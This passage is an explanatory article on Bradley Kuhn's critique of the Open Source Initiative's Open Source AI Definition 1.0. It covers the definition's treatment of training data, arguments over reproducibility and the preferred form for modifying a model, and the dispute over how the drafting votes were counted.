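# Bradley Kuhn's critique of the Open Source AI Definition and its treatment of training data

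## What the Open Source AI Definition requires, and who Bradley Kuhn is

The Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) sets the criteria for calling an artificial intelligence system "open source". The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a US nonprofit, released version 1.0 on 28 October 2024. Under the definition, developers must describe their training data but need not release all of it. Bradley Kuhn, a veteran of the free software movement, responded within days that this erodes the meaning of "open source" and that OSI should reissue the document only as recommendations.

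OSI's standing to define open source AI comes from its work on software, where it has maintained *The Open Source Definition* (OSD) since the late 1990s. It adapted the OSD from the guidelines of Debian, a volunteer project that produces a version of the Linux operating system, and it approves licences that meet the definition. The OSD's second clause requires source code, the text that programmers write and read, and says it must be "the preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program". This is roughly whatever the program's own makers would open to fix a bug. Without the preferred-form requirement, a company could claim to comply by publishing scrambled code or the output of an intermediate translation step, both of which the clause bans.

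The clause is based on four freedoms that OSI took from the older definition of free software: to use a program, study it, modify it and share it. Studying and modifying a program are barely possible without its source code. Software that comes with all four freedoms is called free and open source software (FOSS).

Kuhn joined this movement in 1992 and was executive director of the Free Software Foundation, its oldest organisation, from 2001 to 2005. There he led enforcement of the GPL, a "copyleft" licence that requires anyone who distributes a program under it to pass on the source code under the same terms. By his own account he also invented the Affero GPL, which extends that duty to companies that modify a program and let people use it over a network. Since 2006 he has worked for the Software Freedom Conservancy (SFC), a US nonprofit that supports free software projects and enforces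 their licences, first as a volunteer, from 2011 as its first staff member, and now as its Policy Fellow. Much licence enforcement depends on whether a distributor has handed over source code from which somebody could actually rebuild the program, and Kuhn's complaint about AI is similar. Kühn (2024), using the current spelling of his name, objected in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"* that the OSAID fails to secure "reproducibility by the public of the scientific process" of building AI systems.

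### Why a model has no obvious source code

With ordinary software, people write source code, a compiler translates it into a form the machine can run, and anyone who has the source can repeat the translation. Developers build a machine-learning model differently. They first gather training data, which for a large language model means an enormous body of text. They write code to clean and filter it and to cut it into tokens, the short chunks that the model handles as numbers. The model begins as a fixed arrangement of calculations, called the architecture, and a set of numbers, called weights, whose starting values are more or less arbitrary. The training code feeds in a passage, has the model predict the next token, measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. It repeats this step a very large number of times, using thousands of specialised chips for the biggest models,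 to produce the finished weights. Running them takes comparatively little code.

Nobody wrote those weights by hand, and programmers can't read them as they read source code. Yet developers who want to alter a model often start from its weights and fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on a small set of new examples. This doesn't require the original data, but other changes do. The reliable way to remove everything a model learned from a bad batch of documents is to take the batch out and train again. Which form is "preferred" therefore depends on the modification. The Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) describes the four freedoms as the easy part of the work and the equivalent of "source code" as the hard part. Kuhn and OSI disagree mainly about whether training data belongs in that equivalent.

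### The three requirements

Version 1.0 of the definition is still current. As of November 2026, the Open Source Initiative had just held the first of a series of gatherings about the definition's future, according to its *Open Source AI Salons* (2026).

The Open Source Initiative restates the four freedoms for AI systems and says that exercising them requires access to the "preferred form". For machine learning, that form must include three elements.

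The first is Data Information: "sufficiently detailed information about the data used to train the system", enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" one. It has three parts:

1. A complete description of all the training data, including any that the developer cannot share. It covers where the data came from, its scope and characteristics, how the developer obtained and selected it, how people labelled it, and how the developer processed and filtered it.
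2. A list of all publicly available training data and where to get it.
3. A list of all training data that third parties can supply, for a fee or otherwise, and where to get it.

The second element is the complete source code for training and running the system, including whatever the developer used to process and filter the data. The third is the parameters, chiefly the weights. OSI says these might include, for example, snapshots from intermediate stages of training. The definition applies the same data and code requirements to the phrase "open source weights", so a release of weights alone does not qualify under that name either.

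Some of these requirements are stricter than they look. *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0*, a post by copyright lawyers on a Wolters Kluwer legal blog, calls the disclosure duty "rather expansive" and points out that it has no exception for trade secrets. The code must carry an "OSI-approved" licence, and the Data Information and weights must come under "OSI-approved" terms. In *Open Source When We Say So*, the lawyer Kyle Mitchell observes that a developer could release everything under a new licence permitting any use and still not meet the definition until OSI had approved that licence. The OSD never made OSI's approval a condition in this way.

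The central test is much looser because OSI does not define "substantially equivalent". A reader cannot tell whether a rebuilt model has to match the original's scores on standard tests, its behaviour on particular inputs, or only its general abilities. An earlier draft, version 0.0.8, was a little more informative, as it referred to recreating the system "using the same or similar data". OSI's *Explaining the concept of Data information* also indicated that equivalence did not require the same data. In its example, a model whose makers had licensed data directly from Reddit could qualify if an outsider could build an equivalent with Reddit text from an existing public web archive.

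### Four classes of data, and a gap between two documents

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) published *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* (the FAQ) alongside the definition. The FAQ sorts training data into four classes by legal status and allows all four in an open source AI system.

- *Open* data is data that people may copy, preserve, modify and reshare. The FAQ's rule is that it "must be shared".
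- *Public* data is open to inspection for as long as it stays online. The developer must disclose it, with full details of where to find it.
- *Obtainable* data is available from somebody, possibly at a price. The same disclosure rule applies.
- *Unshareable* data is data that the developer has an explainable reason to withhold, such as personal information. The developer must describe it closely enough that, in OSI's example, a hospital could assemble a dataset of identical structure from its own patients.

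The rule for open data is not in the definition, though it is easy to assume it is. The definition requires developers to describe and list data, and its phrase "under OSI-approved terms" applies to the description, which it calls Data Information.

This hardly matters for much open data, since a list of what is publicly available and where to get it already lets the recipient obtain the data. The definition and the FAQ differ over data that a developer owns, could lawfully publish and has not published. Such data is neither publicly available nor offered by a third party, so the definition requires only a description of it, while the FAQ requires the developer to release it. Elsewhere in the FAQ, OSI includes "all legally shareable data" in the preferred form, which also suggests that the developer must release it.

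OSI knew of the discrepancy before the release. Ahead of the first release candidate, Nick wrote in a forum announcement, *The OSAID requires training data to be shared*, that developers with the right to share their training data must do so, and that this had been the rule since early in the drafting. A participant replied that an FAQ is by most accounts informative rather than normative (it explains a rule but does not make one) and asked whether the main text would change too. Nick answered that it was receiving "similar changes". The release candidate, OSI's *The Open Source AI Definition* 1.0-RC1, had the three-part list but did not require developers to share the data. For the final version, OSI tightened "a detailed description" of the data to "the complete description" but still did not require sharing.

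OSI's reading has some support in the text. The definition mentions "unshareable" data as a special case, which suggests that its drafters expected developers to share the rest. It also says the preferred form "must include" the three elements, which could be read as a minimum that the FAQ adds to. But a developer who meets the minimum has met the definition, and the text requires only that "unshareable" data be described. OSI's own checklist for reviewers also suggests that developers need not release their datasets. It lists datasets beside research papers, technical reports and data cards (short summaries of a dataset), and tells reviewers to work from the other documents when a developer has not released the datasets. It does not tell reviewers to check why the developer withheld them, though OSI warns that the checklist is not a manual for evaluating systems.

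Outside readers mostly agree with the plain wording. In *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024), the think tank Open Future, which had organised a workshop on data sharing with OSI that September, welcomes the definition overall but finds that it does not require open data. It also regrets that OSI did not mention open sharing even as an optional way to satisfy the rule. In a message to a Debian mailing list, *Re: Concerns regarding the "Open Source AI Definition" 1.0-RC2* (2025), a harsher critic proposed an honest FAQ entry on what kind of data the definition requires: "None." That is accurate about the delivery of data, but it overstates the case because the required lists and descriptions are a real burden.

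OSI's later summaries have not settled the point. In 2025 OSI described the requirement as the complete training data, or detailed information "when distribution isn't possible", which is the FAQ's rule. OSI's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) presents the training data and "a detailed account" of its making as unconditional alternatives, which is much closer to the definition. The binding text supports the critics, but the FAQ is good evidence of what OSI intended. No one has the job of deciding between the two readings, because OSI reviews legal documents and declines to review individual AI systems.

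### A worked example

Suppose a company builds a model that answers medical questions. It trains the model on openly licensed textbooks, on 10,000 question-and-answer pairs that its own staff wrote, on health pages from the web, on a journal archive that it bought from a publisher, and on patient records from a partner hospital. It must release its code and the weights in any case. Its duties on data look like this:

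| Training data | What the company must publish | What a recipient still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks (open) | A description and the place to download them; under the FAQ, the books themselves | Nothing, while the downloads last |
| Staff-written pairs (open under the FAQ) | Under the definition, a description; under the FAQ, the pairs | The pairs, if the company follows only the definition |
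| Web pages (public) | A description and a list of where they are | Pages that have changed or gone offline |
| Journal archive (obtainable) | A description and the name of the seller | The archive, until the recipient pays for it |
| Patient records (unshareable) | A description of their origin, structure, selection, labelling and filtering | The records, permanently |

OSI wanted a rule about information because of data like the web pages, which a company may be able to train on lawfully but not republish. A participant in OSI's forum thread *Explaining the concept of Data information* described text that is free to read online, whose owner has neither objected to AI training nor granted a licence. The company can still record which version of each page it took, when it took it, and how it processed the text.

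A recipient of this model could run it, fine-tune it, read the filtering code, and train a similar model using another hospital's records in place of the missing ones. If they could pay for the computing, they could also retrain on the remaining data alone, an option OSI describes in its FAQ. They could not search the missing records for the source of a strange diagnosis, or repeat the original training run to check that the published weights came from the data the company described. OSI notes that exact repetition is difficult even with every file, but no outsider can attempt it without the records.

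### The systems that OSI's volunteers reviewed

During the drafting, volunteers tested the definition on existing systems. According to the FAQ, five passed: Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI; OLMo, from the nonprofit institute Ai2; Amber and CrystalCoder, from the LLM360 project; and Google's T5. BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably pass if their makers changed the licence or other legal terms. Meta's Llama 2, X's Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because they lacked required components, had legal terms at odds with open source principles, or both. These results date from 2024, and OSI states that they "are not certifications of any kind".

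They are also rougher than a list of passes and failures suggests. Mer, who coordinated the reviews and wrote the *Initial Report on Definition Validation*, explains that the volunteers worked from draft 0.0.8. For each component of a system, they looked for the legal document that governed it and judged whether that document allowed use, study, modification and sharing. For seven of the systems, they had no help from the makers, often could not find the documents, and left many blanks. Mer later reported little further progress. The reviewers counted Mixtral as a failure because an outside list showed that Mistral had not released its data-processing code under an approved licence. Falcon changed category. In its explanation of draft 0.0.8, OSI had counted it among the systems that would fail under any licence because they lacked Data Information.

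The reviewers also did not test whether a skilled person could rebuild a system. When a forum participant asked about this, the reply was that the exercise could not properly test the idea while volunteers were unable to find the components. Nor did the reviews cover the disputed case, a system released with its full training and data-processing code but without the data. A later forum post, *The Open Source AI Definition used in the wild*, reports that every system that qualified had released its training datasets. Its author asked whether anyone knew of a system that fit the disputed case, and nobody in the thread named one.

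## Kuhn's argument that training data must be public, and OSI's answer

Kuhn's objection doesn't depend on whether anyone has yet released a system with its code but without its data, because it concerns what the definition permits. In his post of 31 October 2024, Kuhn complained that OSI asks too little about "the licensing and public disclosure of training sets", so that the public cannot reproduce the work of building an "open source" model. The post is short and leaves some of the reasoning to the reader. In full, the argument goes roughly like this:

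1. A system is open source only if the public can reproduce the process of building it. (Reconstructed. Kuhn treats the lack of reproducibility as a fault but doesn't argue that open source requires it.)
2. The public can reproduce that process only if the developer discloses the training data and licenses it suitably. (Stated, in compressed form.)
3. The OSAID does not require enough disclosure or licensing. (Stated.)
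4. The OSAID therefore allows developers to call a system open source when it denies users rights they deserve. (Stated less directly. Kuhn says he can no longer promise that whatever OSI calls open source gives people those rights.)

The claim about the OSAID is the easiest to check, and it is correct: even on OSI's more generous reading, the patient records used to train a medical model stay private. The main dispute is over whether open source requires reproducibility, and whether reproducibility requires the data. OSI made most of its case before Kuhn's post, during the drafting or at the release, and its director Stefano Maffulli later answered a different critic. These arguments still bear directly on Kuhn's premises.

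### What it takes to reproduce a model

Programmers call a build reproducible when anyone who starts from the same source gets the same program, bit for bit. Scientists usually use the word more loosely, to mean that others can follow the method and get results that agree.

Releasing all the training data doesn't guarantee strict reproducibility. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) lists what determines a model's final weights: the code, the data, the training settings, the random numbers actually drawn, the software versions and the hardware. Two people with the same code and data can therefore end up with different weights. Exact repetition is possible with enough control, and Hatta cites an experiment that reproduced seven deep-learning models exactly, but the cost of retraining makes this much harder for large language models. Kuhn, however, asks for reproducibility of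 "the scientific process", which fits the looser meaning. Outsiders must be able to repeat the work and compare their result with what the developer reported, but they don't have to match every number.

The Open Source Initiative replies in its FAQ that the OSD enabled full reproducibility for software but never mandated it, and that Data Information follows the same approach. OSI is right about the history, since Debian and other projects have spent more than a decade making their builds reproducible without the OSD requiring it. But the comparison helps OSI less than it seems to, because someone with a program's source code can normally compile a working program, even if some bytes differ, while someone without the training data cannot start rebuilding the model. In the same FAQ, OSI lists the ability to rebuild the Linux kernel from source as one difference between the kernel and an AI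 system. OSI gives this as a reason for writing a separate definition, but it is also an ability that users of AI systems lose.

Another objection is cost. At a public session on 29 October, the OSI board's vice chair, Thierry Carrez, said that rebuilding models is not a practical goal if only "a handful of companies and a handful of governments" can afford it (Brockmeier, 2024, *OSI board AMA at All Things Open*). Readers replied below the article that people can rebuild small models on ordinary hardware, and that few people had computers and compilers in the early days of open source. Another problem with the cost argument is that high costs limit how many people can use a freedom, whereas withholding the data takes it from everyone, including the universities and rival companies that could pay. If one of them repeats the training and publishes its findings, everyone else benefits.

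Reproducibility is a good argument for disclosing training data, but only a partial one for the free licensing Kuhn wants. To repeat a training run, a researcher needs access to the data and permission to copy it. A free licence also lets the researcher alter the dataset and redistribute it, including commercially. Data that its owner offers for research only would be enough to check a developer's work. The rest of the case for free licensing has to come from the four freedoms, particularly from what people need to modify a model.

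### The preferred form for modifying a model

Kuhn believes that publicly available, freely licensed training data is "the ideal and preferred form for modification" of these systems. The OSD requires the preferred form, but Kuhn does not conclude that the data must therefore be required. He writes that he does not know "for sure (yet)" whether using such data exclusively is the only way to respect users' rights. He thinks there may be "an acceptable spot for compromise" on licensing, availability and reproducibility, and he expects the best minds in the field to need at least a decade to find it.

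Kuhn has doubts because a model is, in his words, "highly lossy compression" of its data. Lossy compression permanently discards detail, as a JPEG file does with a photograph. A compiled program corresponds fairly closely to its source, because the compiler translates it by fixed rules. In a model, one document among billions usually leaves only a faint trace, although models do sometimes repeat passages word for word. Kuhn concludes that models are philosophically "much more complicated" than compiled programs. He doesn't say which side this favours, and it could favour either. Nobody can reliably recover the full dataset from the weights, so users depend on the developer for it. But most documents matter little individually, so it is harder to argue that users lose an essential freedom when some are missing.

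Other critics have no such doubts. In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”* (2024), the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that for a neural network "the training data is the source code", and that a definition allowing secret data therefore "makes no sense". Bruce Perens, who wrote the original OSD, proposes a two-sentence rule that the system's software must comply with the OSD and so must the training data, because the data is the model's source code. FOSS Force's *Is AI Compatible With Free Software?* (2025) reprints the rule. Later accounts tend to attribute this stronger position to Kuhn's side. Hatta, for example, credits SFC with arguing that Data Information falls short of the preferred-form standard because an equivalent dataset is not the original. Kuhn's post comes close to this argument but doesn't make it.

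OSI's reply is a stronger objection to Perens and Schneier than to Kuhn. OSI says that practitioners do not necessarily use the training data when they modify a trained model, and that its volunteers considered the training and data-processing code more important for that purpose. This is true of fine-tuning, which accounts for much everyday work. If "source code" means whatever people open to make a change, the weights could reasonably count as source code.

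According to a statement on Debian's website, however, fine-tuning is only one kind of modification. Changing the tokenizer to support a new language, enlarging the context window (the amount of text a model can handle at once) or improving the architecture takes more than the model file. If only fine-tuning counts, the definition leaves out people who can make deeper changes. The context window is a weaker example, because developers often enlarge it by training a released model further on long documents, and any suitable documents will do. A substantially new architecture does generally require training from scratch, but perhaps not on the same data.

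Debian developers have a more useful test from older arguments about software. They ask whether the form in which an author released a work leaves him with an advantage over others. A company that publishes a model's weights but withholds the dataset has such an advantage, because it can correct the data, retrain, and know that any difference in the result comes from the correction. Others can train on a substitute dataset, but then they can't tell whether a difference comes from the correction or the substitute.

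### What the data makes possible

A study published in August 2025 by researchers from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute gives some idea of how large this advantage is. They trained models from scratch after filtering out text about dangerous biology. The filtered models resisted attempts to teach them the material for up to 10,000 steps of further training, far longer than models whose makers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. So some changes work much better when a developer makes them in the data rather than in finished weights. This doesn't quite establish that users need the *original* data, since someone with good filtering code and a comparable collection of text could do much the same.

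Studying a particular model, however, requires its actual training data rather than a similar corpus. In April 2025 Ai2 released OLMoTrace, a tool that searches the trillions of tokens in its OLMo models' training data and shows the documents that contain the same wording as a model's answer. A user can then see whether a false claim probably came from a web page or was put together by the model. Checking for tampering also requires the actual data. Hatta points out that nobody can audit a huge model by reading its weights, so the only way to rule out poisoned data is to check that the stated inputs produce the stated model.

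The case for the original data is therefore stronger for the freedom to study than for the freedom to modify. OSI partly agrees. Its FAQ calls training data "important for studying" AI systems and says that open data is the best way to let users do so. But the OSAID follows the OSD in asking for the preferred form for making *modifications*, and OSI's position is strongest on modification. Kuhn's complaint about the scientific process mainly concerns study, and the usefulness of fine-tuning doesn't answer it.

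### The ideal that SFC described

Six days before Kuhn's post, his employer, the Software Freedom Conservancy (SFC), described what a good system would look like in *SFC Announces Aspirational Statement on LLM-backed generative AI for Programming* (2024). The statement came from a committee that SFC had convened in 2022, after Microsoft's GitHub announced the coding assistant Copilot. The statement's principle is "FOSS in, FOSS out, and FOSS throughout". The developer would release the software, the weights and the training settings under a free licence, and would identify all the training data, which would be under a FOSS licence and free to obtain on the public internet. The system would also help users with licence notices, since a coding assistant may reproduce somebody's licensed code.

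The committee called the statement aspirational and wrote that it was not "prescriptive nor definitional". It explained that when FOSS activists had faced new technology before, they had written down the bare minimum they would accept, and companies then tried to pass off their products as "FOSS enough". An aspirational statement doesn't set a minimum that companies can claim to meet.

This matters for reading Kuhn, because SFC's ideal is much stricter than anything he says a definition must contain. It would also make a poor definition. The committee wanted people to use the system only to create FOSS, which is coherent as a hope about users but, as a licence condition, would break the OSD's rule against restricting fields of use. The statement also covers only programming assistants, which are trained largely on code, much of it already under a free licence, and does not address what a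 hospital should do.

### Data that developers cannot publish

The best argument from the Open Source Initiative (OSI) concerns developers who may train on data but may not distribute it. The examples it gave while defending an earlier draft of the definition included the Pile, the dataset behind EleutherAI's Pythia models, which went offline after a copyright complaint. The Pile appeared to be legal to share in Japan, while its status in the EU was unclear. OSI asked whether Pythia would be open source only in Japan, and whether a model would stop being open source when its dataset disappeared. Ai2 moved Dolma, the dataset for OLMo, from a restrictive licence to a permissive one, but a licence from Ai2 cannot settle the rights of everyone whose text is in the dataset. *On the current definition of open-source AI*, a post by an Ai2 researcher in the newsletter Interconnects, concedes that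 only some of Dolma is entirely clear of such questions.

Lawmakers often deliberately treat analysing data differently from sharing it. EU copyright exceptions for text and data mining let developers copy protected works to analyse them, but not put the copies online. The Open Source Initiative's *Copyright law makes a case for requiring data information* profiles Felix Reda, a volunteer in the drafting, and treats copyright as a reason to prefer information about training data over open datasets. A rule requiring open datasets would prevent open source developers from using the exceptions, while developers of proprietary models still could. Open Future's *Copyright challenges in open source AI development in the European Union* (2026) finds that the rules on sharing data still differ across the EU, so researchers duplicate one another's work on web data. It recommends a statutory right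 to share data for scientific research.

Medical records raise privacy problems that no copyright reform would solve. In federated learning, hospitals or phones train a shared model without sending their data anywhere, so there is no central dataset to release. Maffulli cited both cases in a reply under Schneier's post on 10 November 2024. He wrote that an open source system must release all the data its developer can legally share, a rule that is in the FAQ but not in the definition's text. He also asked whether readers wanted open source AI built on medical data or with federated learning.

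Schneier had already granted that OSI "has a point" about such data, and suggested calling these systems "open weights". The legal argument is not a good answer to that suggestion, because a developer may have an excellent reason for withholding data, but the recipient still doesn't have it. OSI also appeals to precedent, noting that the GNU project tolerated exceptions for system libraries, the standard components of an operating system. But users generally already had those libraries, and they don't have a hospital's patient records.

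The Free Software Foundation (FSF) distinguishes between whether a machine-learning application is free and whether using it is ethical. In a preliminary position from October 2024, quoted by FOSS Force, it said that an application is free only if its training data and the related scripts respect the four freedoms. A developer may have "valid moral reasons" to withhold medical data, but the application is then nonfree. Using it could still be "ethically excusable" if it does a specialised job vital to society, such as diagnosing disease. The FSF added the conditions that the software must be free and that users must be able to train the model further, retrain it differently from scratch, or both.

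An OSI-side reply in the forum thread *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition* read the FSF's position as close to OSI's, since both organisations deny that data is source code "in the usual sense", and argued that the FSF had not unequivocally required free data. But the FSF's director, Zoë Kooyman, confirmed to Cassel (2024), in *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition*, that the FSF does require it. Kooyman and Siewicz's slides for a later talk, *Free Software Foundation’s criteria for free machine learning applications*, say both that the non-software parts of a model have no equivalent of source code and that training data should be free. One can therefore accept OSI's point about source code and still require the data. The slides also list as an open question whether it is morally justifiable to use a system with no available training data, so the FSF has not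 settled its own exception. In 2026 the FSF still counted "complete training inputs" among the things users need, according to Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*.

The Free Software Foundation (FSF) had also recommended Kuhn's post to its members in its newsletter, *Free Software Supporter* (2024). There, the FSF called the failure to require reproducibility an "especially fatal oversight", which is more severe than Kuhn's own wording.

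Under the FSF's approach, OSI would lose the label, which has value. Interconnects expects lawmakers to use a definition of open source AI to decide which developers get exemptions from regulation. OSI wants medical developers who publish nearly everything to have that incentive. The FSF uses the word "free" to tell users what they are getting.

### A hospital model under three rules

Suppose a hospital trains a model to find lung disease in X-rays. It uses 50,000 scans of its own patients and 100,000 from a university collection that anyone may download for non-commercial use. The hospital publishes the code, the weights and a full description of the data.

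| Rule | Is the model open source? | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|---|
| Data described (the OSAID) | Yes | Fine-tune it, or build a similar model with their own patients' scans |
| Data public | No, but a version trained only on the university's scans would be | Inspect every scan behind that version, remove bad ones and retrain |
| Data public and freely licensed | No, and neither is the university-only version | With a different, freely licensed collection: all of the above, and share or sell a corrected dataset |

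If the model performs badly on women over 80, the OSAID allows another hospital to add scans of its own patients in that group. If the description of the data is good, the hospital can also find out how many such patients the original data included. It cannot check the original scans for wrong labels. Either of the stricter rules would allow that check, but only for a model that was not trained on scans of the first hospital's patients and might well perform worse.

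Perens and the FSF would reserve the name for models that meet the strictest rule. Under the FSF's 2024 position, doctors could probably still use the full model, since its software is free and others can train it further. Kuhn's reproducibility argument supports at least the middle rule. His ideal is the strictest rule, but his post leaves open whether a weaker one would be acceptable. The rules differ less on privacy than OSI's argument implies, because researchers have repeatedly extracted training data from finished models. A hospital that cannot risk exposing its records also has to worry about publishing the weights.

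### How small the niche would be

OSI warns in its FAQ that requiring all training data to be open would confine open source AI to a "tiny" niche. A participant in OSI's forum thread *Training data access* doubted that anyone could train a capable language model entirely on freely licensed material and expected little beyond "toy examples", but asked to be corrected if wrong.

For images, some evidence supports the pessimism. Shcherbakov, Dalaud and Peukert (2025), in *AI needs better data than the law allows*, examined LAION-5B, one of the largest public image datasets, and found that fewer than 0.01% of the images were clearly licensed for unrestricted use. Filtering by licence also left a severely biased collection. Some of the other images may be free to use but not clearly labelled, which doesn't help a developer who has to prove that they are.

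Efforts to build openly licensed datasets have gone better for text. Cassel reports that in November 2024 the French company Pleias released Common Corpus, with over two trillion tokens of permissibly licensed text. In June 2025 EleutherAI and its collaborators released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text, and trained two models on it with seven billion weights each. These performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which Meta had trained on unlicensed text with similar amounts of computing. But Llama 2 came out in 2023, and matching it is only weak evidence about whether openly licensed text could support anything near the leading models of 2026, which were trained with far more data and computing.

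OSI also worries about competition. Its *Why datasets built on public domain might not be enough for AI* argues that large companies can buy licences and fight lawsuits, so confining open developers to public-domain sources could entrench those companies. That is a reason to be careful about requiring free licences, but it has less force against requiring publication alone. All five systems that passed OSI's review had published their data at some point. Most of them would probably have failed a free-licensing rule, since their datasets drew heavily on ordinary web pages and other copyrighted text.

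## Kuhn's argument that the definition came too early, and how OSI adopted it

Kuhn's other main complaint would stand even if OSI were right about training data. He thinks nobody yet knows where to draw the line for AI, so OSI should have offered its text as "recommendations" or "guidelines". Instead, he writes, OSI gave it "equivalent authority to their OSD". His employer, the Software Freedom Conservancy (2024), put the complaint more gently, writing that the definition "serves well as initial recommendations" but that it was too soon for a definitive one.

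Kuhn seems to have stayed out of OSI's forum during the drafting, since a search finds no posts by him there. His documented case is in his blog post, where he leaves most of the community's complaints about the process to other writers. The forum critics quoted below, chiefly Sam Johnston and Stefano Zacchiroli, made their own arguments.

### How training data became "a benefit, not a requirement"

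The Open Source Initiative (OSI) began studying AI in 2022 with podcasts and panel discussions. In early 2023 it proposed a drafting process modelled on the one for version 3 of the GPL, to run through 2024 and finish in 2025. According to OSI's final report on the process, its partners all worried that this was too slow, because "open source AI" might become a generic term or EU regulators might define it themselves. OSI hired a firm called Do Big Good to run what it called a co-design process, and launched it publicly in October 2023 at the All Things Open conference in Raleigh, North Carolina. Participants in workshops in Monterey, Raleigh and Addis Ababa adapted the four freedoms to AI.

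The treatment of training data was harder to settle. In February 2024 OSI set up four working groups, each studying one system: Meta's Llama 2, EleutherAI's Pythia, the language model BLOOM, and OpenCV, a computer-vision project. Members voted on which components people need in order to use, study, modify and share a system, and OSI ranked the components by total votes. The weights and the code for running a model were rated "required", data-processing code "likely required", and training datasets "maybe required". OSI set the cutoff between "likely required" and "maybe required", a choice it later called arbitrary, and in March it wrote the components above the cutoff into version 0.0.6 of the definition.

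OSI treated this line as a hypothesis to test. It wanted to know whether a rule that didn't require releasing datasets would admit Pythia, whose dataset faced a legal challenge, and still exclude Llama, Grok and Phi. The volunteer reviews that followed suggested that it would.

On 21 June the Open Source Initiative's board voted to require a definition in time for its October meeting in Raleigh, according to its minutes. The text had to have the support of people who deploy, use or are subject to AI, offer "positive examples of AI systems" and be "rooted in current practice". Josh Berkus and Aeva Black opposed the motion and Pamela Chestek abstained, but the minutes don't record their reasons. OSI's final report presents the deadline as a response to the 2023 consultations, so the board may have settled on it informally much earlier.

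OSI published version 0.0.9 in August. Its announcement, *Community input drives the new draft of the Open Source AI Definition*, described training data as "a benefit, not a requirement". OSI reasoned that people don't need the data to modify a model, because the model has already learned from it. It also cited legal limits on sharing data and Indigenous communities' own rules about who may share their knowledge.

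Participants in the forum thread *Draft v.0.0.9 of the Open Source AI Definition* objected to the draft for opposing reasons. An academic who had taken part on and off declined to endorse it. He thought "sufficiently detailed information" was so vague that companies would lobby over its meaning. Another participant thought OSI was asking for too much. He argued that plenty of software under permissive licences comes without everything needed to rebuild it, so an openly licensed model with high-level information about its data should qualify.

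### The dispute over the votes

In September Johnston, a developer at the volunteer research lab Kwaai, recounted the working groups' votes. He posted the results in the Open Source Initiative's *We heard you*, a forum thread that OSI had opened to collect concerns. OSI had credited training datasets with 20 votes. Johnston found 28:

| Votes that people need the training datasets to | BLOOM group | OpenCV group | Pythia group | Llama 2 group | All groups |
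|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| study the system | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 15 |
| modify it | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| use it | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| share it | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All four freedoms | 11 | 10 | 4 | 3 | 28 |

The difference came from the Llama 2 group, whose members could vote +1, 0 or −1 on each component, while the other groups had no negative option. OSI combined the groups' totals, so a −1 from the Llama 2 group could cancel a vote from another group. Two of the Llama 2 group's eight listed members worked for Meta, and Johnston reported that one of them, a lawyer, had always voted against requiring data.

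OSI conceded the point in the same thread. Mer wrote, "Sam's analysis is correct," and explained that the organisers had dropped negative votes after the Llama 2 group because they complicated voting. Nick apologised on OSI's behalf in *We heard you*. Johnston replied that he had suspected something similar and that the error now made more sense to him.

The flaw affected the votes of Zacchiroli, a computer scientist at the Polytechnic Institute of Paris and a member of the Llama 2 group, who had consistently voted that people need the training data to study and modify a model. OSI added the votes on the four freedoms together, so a member who voted +1 on study and modify but −1 on use and share contributed nothing to a component's total. By Johnston's count, Zacchiroli's negative votes across all components had cancelled more than everyone else's combined, 49 to 43.

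OSI says that it removed the negative votes, counted again and got the same result. Johnston's own figures support this, though narrowly. The 27 components he listed average about 19.6 votes, and a component needed one and a half times the average, or about 29.4, to count as "likely required". Training datasets had 28. Johnston pointed out that merging them with testing datasets, as people often do, would add four votes, enough to pass the threshold. He also noted that OSI required "training, validation and testing code", which had only 25 votes in his count, though other rows of the spreadsheet had more votes for much the same code.

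Johnston then tried a clustering algorithm, which sorts the totals into a chosen number of groups. With two groups, training datasets were among the required components, but so were research papers. With three, they were in the middle group. The totals could not have settled the matter, and adding up the four freedoms was probably a worse mistake than the negative votes. Few people need a dataset to run a model or pass it on, so data could score well on only two of the four questions. If all four freedoms are essential, a component that people need for just one of them is still necessary.

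OSI replied that the process "was not supposed to be democratic" but inclusive, and that the split vote had only given it a hypothesis. Sam Johnston was not persuaded, and argued in *The Missing Third Leg* that OSI had decided the question in advance and that the process was "the result of corporate capture". He cited the first public meeting, in January 2024, where a speaker had already raised the possibility of accepting a detailed description of the data. This is weak evidence of a decision, because the speaker raised it as a question, alongside access to the full dataset.

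Zacchiroli's view is more persuasive. In *We heard you* he described the vote as a 50/50 split, not a consensus, and called the rule on data a political decision that OSI was "entirely entitled to make". He objected mainly to the name, and wanted a stricter standard for anything called "open source AI".

### Paris and Raleigh

OSI held a workshop on training data in Paris on 10 and 11 October, using a draft paper that Alek Tarkowski of Open Future wrote in September. Eighteen experts from 15 countries discussed how developers should design and license datasets and how governments should regulate them. By OSI's account, data was the most contentious outcome of the process. But the first release candidate was already out, and OSI described the workshop's paper as "not contingent on" the release. The participants were due to comment on the revised paper in November, after the definition came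 out.

According to the Open Source Initiative's minutes, the board met in Raleigh on 27 October, and the nine directors present adopted version 1.0 with no recorded dissent. They included Chestek, who had abstained in June. Berkus and Black, the two directors who had opposed the June motion, were not among them. Berkus was absent, and Black was no longer listed as a director.

In its press release the next day, the Open Source Initiative (2024) quoted its chair, Carlo Piana, calling the process "thorough, inclusive and fair". The first endorsers included EleutherAI, LLM360, Common Crawl, the Mozilla Foundation, SUSE, the Eclipse Foundation and Bloomberg, along with 13 individuals. Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon were not on the list. Zacchiroli, who was on it, told a Debian mailing list the day after the release, in the thread *Concerns regarding the "Open Source AI Definition" 1.0-RC2*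 (2024), that he had "fought (and lost)" for mandatory access to data. He still thought it would be good for the world if Meta changed its licences and published its training code to comply.

### Whether OSI fitted the definition to existing systems

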